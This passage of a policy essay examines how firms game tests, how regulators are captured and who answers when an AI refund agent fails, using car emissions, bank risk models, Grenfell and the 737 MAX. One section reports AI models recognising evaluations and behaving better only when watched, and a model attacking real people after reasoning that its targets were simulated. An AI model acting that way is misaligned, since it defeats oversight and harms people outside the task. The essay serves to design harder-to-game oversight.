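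Mathias Reynaert's *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (2021) found that official emissions fell by 14% as carmakers met the new limits. It attributes the whole fall to better technology and gaming, and none of it to a shift towards smaller cars. Reynaert and James Sallee estimated that car buyers probably gained from the gaming on balance, even those misled by the official figures. Gaming was cheaper than real improvement and manufacturers passed on some of the saving, but the extra emissions harmed everyone else.

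So a regulator can't count on customers to report a gamed test, even one whose effects they can see at the petrol pump.

### Banks that measured their own risk

The best evidence on gaming comes from banking, where regulators let large banks help produce the measure. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Under the older approach, the capital requirement for an unsecured company loan was the same however risky the borrower. International rules that Germany introduced in 2007 let a bank use its own models instead, with a supervisor's approval. A bank needed less capital when its model predicted a lower chance of default.

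*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines German company loans from 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 adopted the new model-based approach. They moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each set of models, so for several years each bank had some loans under the new rules and others under the old. The banks predicted defaults for both groups, but only the predictions for loans under the new rules affected their capital requirements.

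| Loans of the 45 banks | Bank's own prediction sets the capital | Prediction has no effect on the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted chance of default in a year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate, from a smaller sample | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks underestimated defaults where a low estimate saved them capital, and were about right or slightly pessimistic elsewhere. This happened in each of the five years, through a downturn and a recovery. They also charged higher interest on the loans they had reported as safer, which suggests they knew about the risk.

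The two groups of loans might have differed in some other way, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, one under each regime. Both banks estimated the chance that the same company would default within a year, and the estimate was 22% to 29% lower where it determined the required capital. For a typical loan of €100, correcting an error of that size would raise the required capital from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09.

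Banks also understated risk most for the borrowers they rated safest, where the formula lowers required capital most for a small reduction in predicted risk. In the quarter of loans with the lowest predictions, banks predicted that 0.06% of borrowers would default, and 0.53% did. Banks with less capital to spare predicted lower risk than other banks did for the same company in the same year. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

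This could happen without anyone falsifying a number. The problem was worse in loans that banks made after the reform, and a loan's predicted risk did not suddenly fall when it moved to the new regime. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to record unfavourable information that was hard to verify, such as a loan officer's doubts about a company's managers. They say their paper is not about outright fraud, and they allow for other explanations. Simple incompetence is an unlikely one, because the approved models were slightly better than the others at distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones.

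A supervisor could have inspected one of these models, found that it worked well, and still missed what happened to the information going into it. If the bank's own reviewers decide which of the refund agent's refusals were wrong, they face the same pressure, and they can give the agent the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases without lying.

### How deployers might game a test

Companies that deploy AI agents could use several of these methods. The examples for the refund agent below are inferences from the bank's incentives, and the last column gives the closest documented behaviour elsewhere.

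| Tactic | How the bank might use it | Documented behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Choose favourable tests | Report results for simple duplicate charges and leave out joint accounts | Carmakers' choice of test conditions; AI developers' choice of results on a public leaderboard |
| Narrow the definition of an incident | Count a refusal as wrong only if the customer complains again within 30 days | English hospitals' relabelling of trolleys as beds |
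| Send hard cases to staff during an audit | Have the agent pass on more doubtful complaints in the month the auditor will sample | English hospitals' use of extra staff while officials measured waiting times |
| Avoid looking | Review no refusals, or delete the agent's logs after a month | No close equivalent; inferred from incentives |

In 2006, the academics Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described how the English health service responded to targets for emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled operations and brought in extra staff for the period when performance was measured. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four-hour limit started only when they came in. Manufacturers also manipulated fire tests on building products before the Grenfell Tower fire in London.

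A firm can pass by running many tests and reporting only the best result, even if each test is honest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tried 27 versions of its models on a popular leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Suppose the bank tests 20 versions of its agent on 1,000 valid claims each, and every version has a true failure rate of 3%. If the regulator accepts any sample with a failure rate of 2% or less, there is about an even chance that at least one version passes. The limit of 12 failures set earlier for the refund agent would reduce that chance to well under 1%. Requiring the bank to register each test in advance and report every result would address the problem more directly.

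A bank that avoids looking for mistakes is harder to catch, because it produces no false evidence. Reed and colleagues list monitoring for failure as one of the four stages of governance that existing regimes expect, so a bank that monitored nothing would be in breach. A bank that monitored only response times would have a better defence. But if the bank bears the burden of proof, having no records does little to help it.

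### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise a test, but an AI model may learn to recognise one even if nobody at the developer, the integrator or the deployer wants it to. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model may then deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or appear safer and more cooperative than it is.

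*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure does not measure how often this changed the model's behavior.

Other evidence suggests that awareness of testing sometimes matters. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that reducing a model's awareness of testing made covert harmful behaviour more common, and increasing it made such behaviour rarer. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post (peralice, 2026), describes a quick experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that tempted it to take an improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a sentence in the instructions mentioned that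 the task measured agents' behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference to the previous version, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The post calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one sentence and one artificial task.

Anthropic's investigators judged that in 43% of audit transcripts Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this doesn't show which way the choices changed or by how much. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

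A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in replications that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to have thought nothing was real. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A regulator would need to know which explanation is right, because only better training would protect customers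 outside the test.

Suppose the refund agent mishandles 5% of valid claims in live use and in tests it doesn't recognise, but only 1% in tests it does recognise. If it recognises 80% of tests, the regulator would measure a failure rate of 1.8%, which is inside the 2% limit. Testing more complaints would make the regulator more confident in that figure without bringing it closer to the live rate of 5%.

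The law on defeat devices is of limited use here. Investigators could look for Volkswagen's code and ask who had approved it, but a model's tendency to behave differently under test comes from training, and perhaps nobody wrote or approved it. It makes more sense to regulate the difference in behaviour, whatever caused it. A property-based standard could require an agent to make the same decisions whether or not it sees signs that it is being tested. An examiner could check this by submitting identical complaints with and without those signs.

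### Tests that are harder to game

Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* describes how the EPA, a week after accusing Volkswagen, told all carmakers that it was adding checks for defeat devices to its tests. A senior official said that manufacturers did not need to know what the checks were. Secret and varied tests are harder to game because firms can't predict them, but their results are also harder to compare. When the EU began testing new diesel models on real roads in 2017, it initially let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, partly because traffic, weather and portable equipment made the measurements less certain.

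A regulator that sent the refund agent unannounced test complaints would have to disguise them, which is difficult. An account with no history and one suspicious charge looks like a test, and a volunteer with a real account can't make a valid claim unless the bank has overcharged them. The regulator could rework old complaints, changing names, dates and amounts, and place them in realistic accounts with the help of a few bank staff sworn to secrecy. Each complaint would be fully useful only once, because the supplier might use the bank's logs to train the agent's next version.

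Comparing test results with live results is more reliable, because an agent would have to behave well in both settings to look good. New European cars now record their own fuel consumption. The European Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the newer official test. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their test figure, mainly because owners charged them less often than the test assumed. The comparison showed where the test was wrong, whether or not the manufacturers had cheated.

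In the earlier example, reviewing 1,000 valid claims from tests and 1,000 from live use would almost certainly expose the difference between the 1.8% test rate and the 5% live rate. If the live rate were 2.5%, still a breach, the regulator would need about 6,700 claims from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten minutes per claim, the review would take more than 2,200 hours. Reviewers should not know which claims came from the test. Live data arrive after the harm, so this comparison can limit how long a bad agent runs but can't replace testing before launch.

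Outside testers may look where neither the firm nor the regulator has thought to, as the West Virginia researchers did. They could do this because anyone can rent a car and drive it. An agent inside a bank is harder to reach, and so is an AI model before release. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released that model without giving it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the British testers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is too late and too narrow, and that outsiders need the same access as employees throughout development. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the answer, but the bank loans support its argument, because testing a finished model would not reveal what people had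 left out of its inputs. However, testers who work inside a company depend on its cooperation and may come to share its views.

A regulator can also reduce what a firm gains from a good score. Later international banking rules limit how far a bank's own models can lower its capital requirement. Its total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the figure under the standard approach. The FCA could similarly let a new agent pay refunds of up to £50 after its first test and raise the limit only as reviewed live results came in. The payment gateway would enforce the limit whether or not the agent treated the situation as a test.

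## How industry comes to shape the standard and its judges

Unannounced tests help only if the regulator wants to find failures and has a standard that counts them. Firms can influence both the regulator's motivation and the standard. They supply much of the regulator's information, hire its former staff, help write its guidance and often pay the companies that certify their products.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator, standard or certifier is steered towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established companies obtain rules, such as licensing requirements, that keep competitors out. Later researchers extended the idea to rules that are too weak or that nobody enforces. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as capture only if it goes against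 the public interest and industry influence helped to produce it. This excludes a bad rule that a regulator writes out of its own ignorance, because industry didn't influence it, and a firm's success in talking a regulator out of a useless test, because the public loses nothing.

### The routes of capture

Industry influence can reach a regulator in several ways. The examples in the last column are invented.

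| Route | How it works | How it might affect the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on industry information | Firms hold the data the regulator needs and choose what to share | The FCA sets its target using error rates that banks volunteered |
| Staff moving between regulator and firm | Officials go easy on a possible employer, or keep a former employer's assumptions | An examiner who hopes to join the agent's supplier passes a doubtful result |
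| Shared outlook | Officials and executives mix socially and come to see problems the same way | Officials think of wrong refusals as teething trouble |
| Industry-written guidance | A trade association explains what a broad duty requires, and the regulator accepts it | The guidance treats a refusal as correct unless the customer complains again |
| Certifiers paid by those they certify | A strict certifier loses business to a lenient one | The supplier picks the testing company and can replace it next year |

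None of this requires bribery, and most of these contacts are also useful. For example, an examiner who once built refund agents will know where they fail. The AI industry meets all three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies as making capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know far more than their regulator, and resources concentrated in a few hands.

Open-ended rules give industry more opportunities to use some of these routes. If the law requires only that banks treat customers fairly, someone must later decide whether an agent may refuse an incomplete complaint. That decision may be made in a guidance note, a meeting or a certifier's report that few outsiders see, and industry can try to influence it each time the question comes up. A numerical target leaves less to decide, but whoever defines a "valid" claim can still make the target easier or harder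 to meet.

Companies that want to influence a prescriptive rule concentrate on its drafting. They might get the threshold for human approval raised from £100 to £1,000, or get the rule to require a product that only one of them sells. Other groups can do the same. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator would face pressure from professions that AI threatens, such as law, medicine and teaching. A rule requiring staff to approve refunds might likewise benefit complaint handlers more than customers. Once a prescriptive rule is in force, though, an outsider can usually tell whether a firm has followed it.

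### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A refurbishment completed the year before had covered the building in aluminium panels with a plastic core that burned fiercely. English building regulations required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", given the building's height, use and position. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the tower's walls did not meet this requirement.

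Builders looked to government guidance to learn what "adequately" meant. For tall buildings, the guidance called for an outer surface rated "Class 0", but this rating came from small tests that did not show how a whole wall would burn. The guidance also restricted combustible insulation and "filler material", and people disagreed about whether the core of a panel counted as filler. In 2001 the government commissioned a large test in which a wall with similar panels burned violently, but it neither published the result nor tightened the guidance.

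In its final report of September 2024, the inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the makers of the panels and insulation. Arconic, which made the panels, concealed that they burned much faster when bent into boxes, the form used at Grenfell, than when riveted flat. Celotex got its insulation through a full-scale test by adding fire-resistant boards, then left them out of its account of the test.

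The organisations that should have caught this depended on manufacturers and builders for income. The Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory privatised in 1997, ran the Celotex test, and the inquiry found it complicit in the rigging. The British Board of Agrément, which certified the panels, had failed to reconcile its need for customers with the need for rigour.

A third body, the National House Building Council (NHBC), sells building inspections as well as warranties. Inside Housing reported evidence to the inquiry that NHBC had started accepting combustible insulation on tall buildings as a direct result of campaigning by the manufacturer, Kingspan. After Kingspan threatened legal action, NHBC agreed to discuss adding more ways to show compliance to an industry group's guidance note. That guidance set the framework for "desktop studies", in which a consultant infers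 from earlier tests that a new wall would pass. According to Building's *NHBC denies allowing use of Kingspan insulation to avoid ‘barrage of claims’*, the inquiry's lawyer accused NHBC of having been "captured". NHBC denied that it had kept approving the insulation to avoid claims from customers. The inquiry concluded that NHBC had been unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how widely builders were using such materials.

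The Kingspan episode is good evidence of capture, but it does little to explain the Grenfell fire. *Written Closing Submissions on behalf of the National House Building Council* points out that NHBC had no part in the Grenfell refurbishment, and that nobody working on it used guidance from NHBC or the industry group. The rigged tests, the misleading certificate and the government's failure to act on what it knew explain the fire better. In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres tall. Inspectors no longer have to decide what is adequate for those walls, but they still need honestly run tests of whether a material burns.

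### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees do some of its certification work, because it can't employ a specialist in every component. About 1,500 people on Boeing's payroll did this work, and an FAA office of just over 40 people oversaw them. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated about 87% of the certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

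The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could automatically push its nose down on a signal from a single sensor. American rules require failures with worse consequences to be rarer, and let the manufacturer decide how to achieve this. Whoever rates the severity of a failure therefore strongly influences how rare it must be. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds, so it rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", well below "catastrophic". That rating allowed the design to rely on one sensor.

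In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react to a mistaken activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, and judged the result catastrophic. A 2020 report by Democratic majority staff of the House transportation committee said that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but it found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

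The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did FAA work. Of those who responded, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which could also have happened to a regulator that industry had not captured. Delegation made the deception harder to catch, because many of the people who could have corrected the FAA's understanding also worked for Boeing. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it and by banning companies from interfering with them.

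### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling in American waters, gave its inspectors a checklist of specific requirements, but these detailed rules did not protect the agency from industry influence. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected billions of dollars a year from their production. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in April 2010, a presidential commission found that the agency had put revenue ahead of safety and lacked the expertise to challenge the companies.

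The Interior Department's inspector general had already found in 2008 that about a third of the staff in a Colorado office handling oil and gas payments had taken gifts from the industry. A second report, published weeks after the explosion, found that inspectors in a Louisiana office had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets. One inspector had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company. Neither report connected the gifts to the explosion.

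Industry influence over the content of the rules probably did more harm. MMS adopted many technical standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, and the commission thought the institute's role as the industry's main lobby group compromised it as a source of safety standards. The industry also resisted the agency's attempts, over many years, to require safety management plans, which became compulsory only after the disaster. The rules did not require a negative-pressure test, which shows whether a well is sealed, or explain how to read one, so an inspector could have enforced every item on the checklist without noticing the gap. The rig's crew misread such a test hours before the explosion.

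The government then broke up MMS so that one agency collected the money and another enforced safety. That removed one conflict of interest, though the new safety agency still needed engineers who could write and question technical standards.

### Research on capture in AI policy

Researchers have found a lot of industry influence on AI policy but much less proof of capture. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts, mostly in the United States. They gave interviewees a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

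Interviewees in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting, which includes deciding which risks get attention and how to measure them. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. The status of technology executives and influence over the media each came up in 7. One interviewee mentioned overwhelming officials with information.

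Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. The majority feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the danger Stigler described. The study contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews also took place before most AI rules applied, so interviewees had little to say about enforcement, the stage at which the fire-safety certifiers and the FAA failed.

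*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 249 cases fitting patterns of capture in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The most common category involved claims such as "regulation stifles innovation". The second was companies breaking or stretching existing laws, such as copyright law, which may be serious but is capture only if it also changes what the government does. These figures count what journalists reported around four contentious events, and can't show how often industry pressure worked.

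*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. This is not what we would expect if companies captured regulators mainly by supplying technical evidence. Companies did not cite their own work significantly more often than other organisations did, although their self-citations more often went to papers that had not yet passed peer review.

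Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the theory that businesses overwhelm officials with information. But a company's most valuable information may be unpublished test data, which a count of citations would miss. Companies can also leave the formal argument to trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Much lobbying also happens in person. Wei and colleagues report that 77% of the registered meetings senior European Commission members held on AI in 2023 were with industry.

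### Who writes the standards

Technical standards give companies a more direct role. Under the EU's AI Act, a supplier that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The people who write that standard therefore decide much of what "an appropriate level of accuracy" means in practice.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members of the European committee writing the AI standards worked for companies or consultancies, while 9% represented civil society. These shares overstate companies' formal power, because national standards bodies vote on the final text, but they are a fair guide to who drafts it. Drafting takes years of meetings, which a large company can pay an engineer to attend and a small charity usually can't.

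In the United States, companies are developing many of the technical conventions for agents. The Agentic AI Foundation, set up in December 2025, oversees the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting agents to tools. All eight of its top-tier founding members were companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. If a regulator later requires agents to record who authorised each action, it will probably have to work with whatever fields such protocols provide.

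Companies naturally sit on standards committees because they have the engineers. Their presence is most worrying when a technical committee settles a question about values. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the example of an international standards document that lists statistical measures of bias. Choosing between those measures means deciding what counts as discrimination. Courts and legislatures normally make that decision and answer to the public for it.

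### Licensed private regulators

In 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed a way to use private expertise without letting industry set the goals. Under their scheme, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators. Each AI company must hire one and may switch to another. The regulators choose their own methods, such as using software to continuously sample a bank's transactions, and can impose requirements and fines. Anthropic would have to hire one of these regulators, so Clark has an interest in how the scheme is designed.

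The FCA might keep its 98% target for the refund agent and license six private regulators. The bank would hire one, give it access to complaints and payments, and follow its instructions. Hadfield and Clark want the regulators to compete on cost and efficiency while the government holds them all to the same outcomes. But the bank might prefer the one that finds the fewest mistakes.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later collapsed. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this kind of conflict of interest more directly in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particulates when the true figure was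 59%. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

Hadfield and Clark answer that the government should audit the private regulators' results and suspend or revoke the licences of regulators that are too lenient. It would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and rival regulators would have a reason to expose cheating. It could cap each regulator's market share so that closing one wouldn't leave half the industry unsupervised. They acknowledge that the scheme needs well-funded officials with technical knowledge, and that a field with only two or three developers may be too small to support competing regulators.

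Auditing a handful of private regulators costs less than auditing every firm, but it can hide a bad firm. Suppose one regulator supervises 40 banks of equal size. Thirty-nine get 1.5% of valid claims wrong and the last gets 20% wrong. The average is just under 2%, so the regulator would meet a 2% target despite the failing bank. To detect that bank, the FCA would also need results for each bank, which reduces the saving.

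How the government pays private regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to model AI companies that see how thorough their regulator is before deciding how safe to be. As an invented example, suppose thorough inspection costs a private regulator an extra £1 million a year.

- If the government pays a flat fee, a careless regulator earns the same fee and saves the £1 million.
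- If it pays only for catching unsafe companies, a thorough regulator frightens its clients into behaving safely, catches nobody and earns nothing.
- If it pays £3 million a year unless it finds that the regulator missed something, carelessness costs more than it saves whenever the chance of discovery is above one in three.

Bova and colleagues recommend the last arrangement, which they call "vigilant incentives". It works only if the government can find what the private regulator missed. The model also leaves out capture itself, such as when a private regulator and its client agree to hide a failure.

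Assigning regulators at random would deal with leniency more directly, as the Gujarat experiment suggests, but the bank could no longer choose a cheaper or better one. The FCA could keep some competition by letting the bank choose its day-to-day supervisor while the FCA picks who checks the results.

California considered a weaker version, SB 813, in 2025. The state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and developers whose models passed would have gained some protection in injury lawsuits. Because certification was voluntary, developers would have bought it only if the protection was worth more than the cost of passing. Certifiers would therefore have had even more reason to be lenient than under Hadfield and Clark's compulsory scheme. The bill stalled in the state senate that year.

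### Telling capture from expertise

A rule that suits the industry may still be a good rule. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not prove capture. A regulator's habit of quoting companies does not prove it either. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 American federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

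The history of a particular decision would be better evidence. Investigators would need to know who proposed the wording, what evidence the regulator had at the time, whether anyone independent had checked the industry's technical claims, and what happened to contrary evidence. The answers can reveal different failures. The FAA never received the ten-second simulator result, so its error on that point came from depending on Boeing for information. The British government had its own test of burning panels and did nothing, so more information from manufacturers would not have fixed that failure.

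A regulator can collect some of this evidence before it adopts a rule. Suppose the banks' trade association proposes counting a refusal by the refund agent as wrong only if the customer complains again within 30 days. It argues, plausibly, that this is cheap to measure and avoids arguments between reviewers. The FCA could have independent reviewers examine 1,000 refusals. If they found 60 wrong ones, and 55 of those customers had complained again, the proposal would be a sensible shortcut. If only six had, it would hide nine-tenths of the mistakes. Adopting the definition without checking might only be careless, but if the FCA saw the second result and adopted the definition anyway without publishing a reason, it would have much more trouble denying capture.

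## Who answers when an agent misses the required outcome

Suppose the FCA uses an honest definition of a wrong refusal, checks a proper sample, and finds that the refund agent handled only 95% of valid claims correctly, short of the bank's 98% target. Under a strict outcome-based rule, the FCA doesn't need to prove anything else, because the reason for the failure doesn't matter. The bank can't excuse itself by saying that no employee chose to refuse those customers, or that nobody can explain why the model refused them.

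### The Dutch benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to select childcare benefit applications for extra checks, and the model gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. Officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many to repay years of benefit, which drove families into debt. According to Reed and colleagues, the authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and blamed a poorly understood AI model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument and held that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for the result. A parliamentary inquiry supported that view in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

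Under EU data protection law, whoever decides why and how to process personal data must do so lawfully and be able to show that they have. Reed and colleagues reason that choosing an autonomous system is a decision about how to process data, so an organisation can't disclaim responsibility for what the system does. The same reasoning would apply to a bank that chose to let an agent decide refunds.

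The Dutch case is an easier test of this principle than an AI agent would be. The model only produced scores, while officials demanded the money and read the law as requiring parents to repay everything, even for small mistakes. Investigators could therefore easily find human decisions to criticise. The regulator's €2.75 million fine also moved money from one part of the state to another. Compensating the families has cost the government billions.

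### From strict duty to due diligence

British financial regulation also sets outcomes that look absolute, but regulators are lenient towards firms that followed guidance and may only require them to prevent the failure from happening again. In practice, this reduces the requirement to something like due diligence. Reed and colleagues add that the requirement also softens because regulators expect firms to manage risk through assessments, safeguards and monitoring. These can reduce failures but never eliminate them, so a regulator that has approved of such a system finds it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure.

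After the refund agent's bad month, the FCA would therefore probably ask whether the bank had tested the agent, sampled its refusals and acted once it saw the problem. If the bank had, the FCA might require only correction and compensation. That is reasonable for a single month, but if the bank misses the 98% target for a year and the FCA accepts its paperwork each time, the target has become a process rule. The FCA could prevent this by accepting diligence as a reason to waive the fine for one bad quarter, but not for two in a row.

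A standard of diligence also gives firms a reason not to monitor their agents too closely. Reed and colleagues point out that thorough monitoring produces evidence that a firm knew about a problem, while minimal monitoring lets it plead ignorance. That evidence can count against the firm under several laws. If the FCA requires a bank to check its credit-scoring agent and the bank finds bias, the same finding could expose it to liability under data protection law and the EU's AI Act.

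### Why nobody has both knowledge and control

Diligence requires someone who can both foresee a failure and prevent it. In an AI supply chain, the company that can foresee a failure may not be the one that can prevent it. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a deployer may not know about a risk: a supplier kept it confidential, the supplier didn't know about it either, or it arose only when two suppliers' products interacted.

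Interaction is the hardest of these to assign. Suppose the integrator's software restarts any task that takes longer than a minute. The developer then updates the model to spend longer on difficult complaints. The agent now pays a refund but runs out of time before recording that the task is finished, so the software restarts it and it pays again. The restart was a sensible precaution, and the update improved the model's answers. The bank made neither change and may not have known about either, but it must still answer for the duplicate payments.

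Reed and colleagues conclude that the regulated firm is liable for risks it can't fully understand or control. They would keep the firm mainly responsible but also hold suppliers to account, according to what each one contributed, knew and could have prevented. But blaming only the deployer is less unfair than it sounds. The bank may be unable to foresee the timing fault, but it can foresee that an agent might pay twice, and a payment gateway that rejects a second refund for the same charge would prevent that whatever the cause.

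### Personal responsibility under the Senior Managers Regime

In British finance, individuals can also answer for a failure. Under the Senior Managers Regime, firms assign each important area of their business to a named person, whom the FCA must approve, and record that person's responsibilities in a formal statement. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take "reasonable steps" to prevent it. Parliament planned to make senior bankers prove they had taken such steps but dropped the idea before the regime began in 2016, so the regulator must prove they did not.

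The bank can therefore owe its customers a result while its head of complaints owes only reasonable care. Relying on a supplier may not satisfy that duty. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and left many unable to use their accounts. TSB's supplier, a sister company, had done much of the work. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620, partly for not making sure the bank had enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

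*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), the full report of the Mills Review, examines how well the regime will work as people hand more decisions to AI. It uses five levels of human involvement. The refund examples here are invented.

| Human role | How staff might handle refunds | Mills's assessment of the Senior Managers Regime |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Staff use AI to look up the refund policy | Works well |
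| Collaborator | Staff and AI work through a complaint together | Works well |
| Consultant | AI recommends a refund and staff decide | Works well, but may need staff to challenge the AI effectively |
| Approver | AI prepares the refund and staff authorise it | Oversight becomes more difficult |
| Observer | AI pays refunds within set limits and staff monitor the results | Meaningful human control becomes difficult to demonstrate |

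The refund agent is mostly at the last level. If the bank moved it up one level, 20 full-time staff would each have to authorise about 5,000 decisions a month, or one every two minutes. The head of complaints would then have to show that two minutes was long enough to catch mistakes.

Mills thinks the named manager still answers for the area when staff only observe, but has more trouble exercising control, and the regulator may struggle to identify who was responsible in practice. Better tools for checking models and future models that are easier to understand could help. What counts as reasonable steps might also change. The head of complaints can't review each refund, but can set the £500 limit, make sure the stop control works, read a sample of refusals every week and record what changed as a result.

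Firms told the review that they wanted to keep the regime but needed clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable, which they still seem to lack. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, criticised the examples of good and poor AI practice that the FCA published in October for revealing little about what the regulator expects. The guidance matters to the FCA, whose chair, Ashley Alder, described reliance on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime as "critical" to keeping pace with AI, according to International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*.

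### Bringing AI suppliers under financial supervision

Britain can supervise some suppliers directly. The Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The company must then assess its resilience every year, test how it would cope with disruption, and rehearse its response to incidents. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected the Treasury to designate major AI providers by the end of the year.

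This regime suits a model provider whose breakdown would stop work at a dozen banks at once. It would do little about a model that stayed online and refused 3% of valid refund claims, because that would hurt customers without threatening the financial system. Mills notes that the FCA's powers under the regime cover only systemic problems, and recommends that the FCA consider asking the government to strengthen them. The regime adds to the banks' own duties without replacing them.

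Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped fund, raise several objections to regulating suppliers this way. Many AI providers are foreign, and their governments may object to British rules. If every country's regulators imposed their own requirements, a provider could face overlapping or conflicting demands. Regulators may also lack the expertise to understand what suppliers tell them. They suggest that the law could require the large AI providers to analyse this information themselves, but that would bring back the problem of regulators depending on industry for information.

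### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

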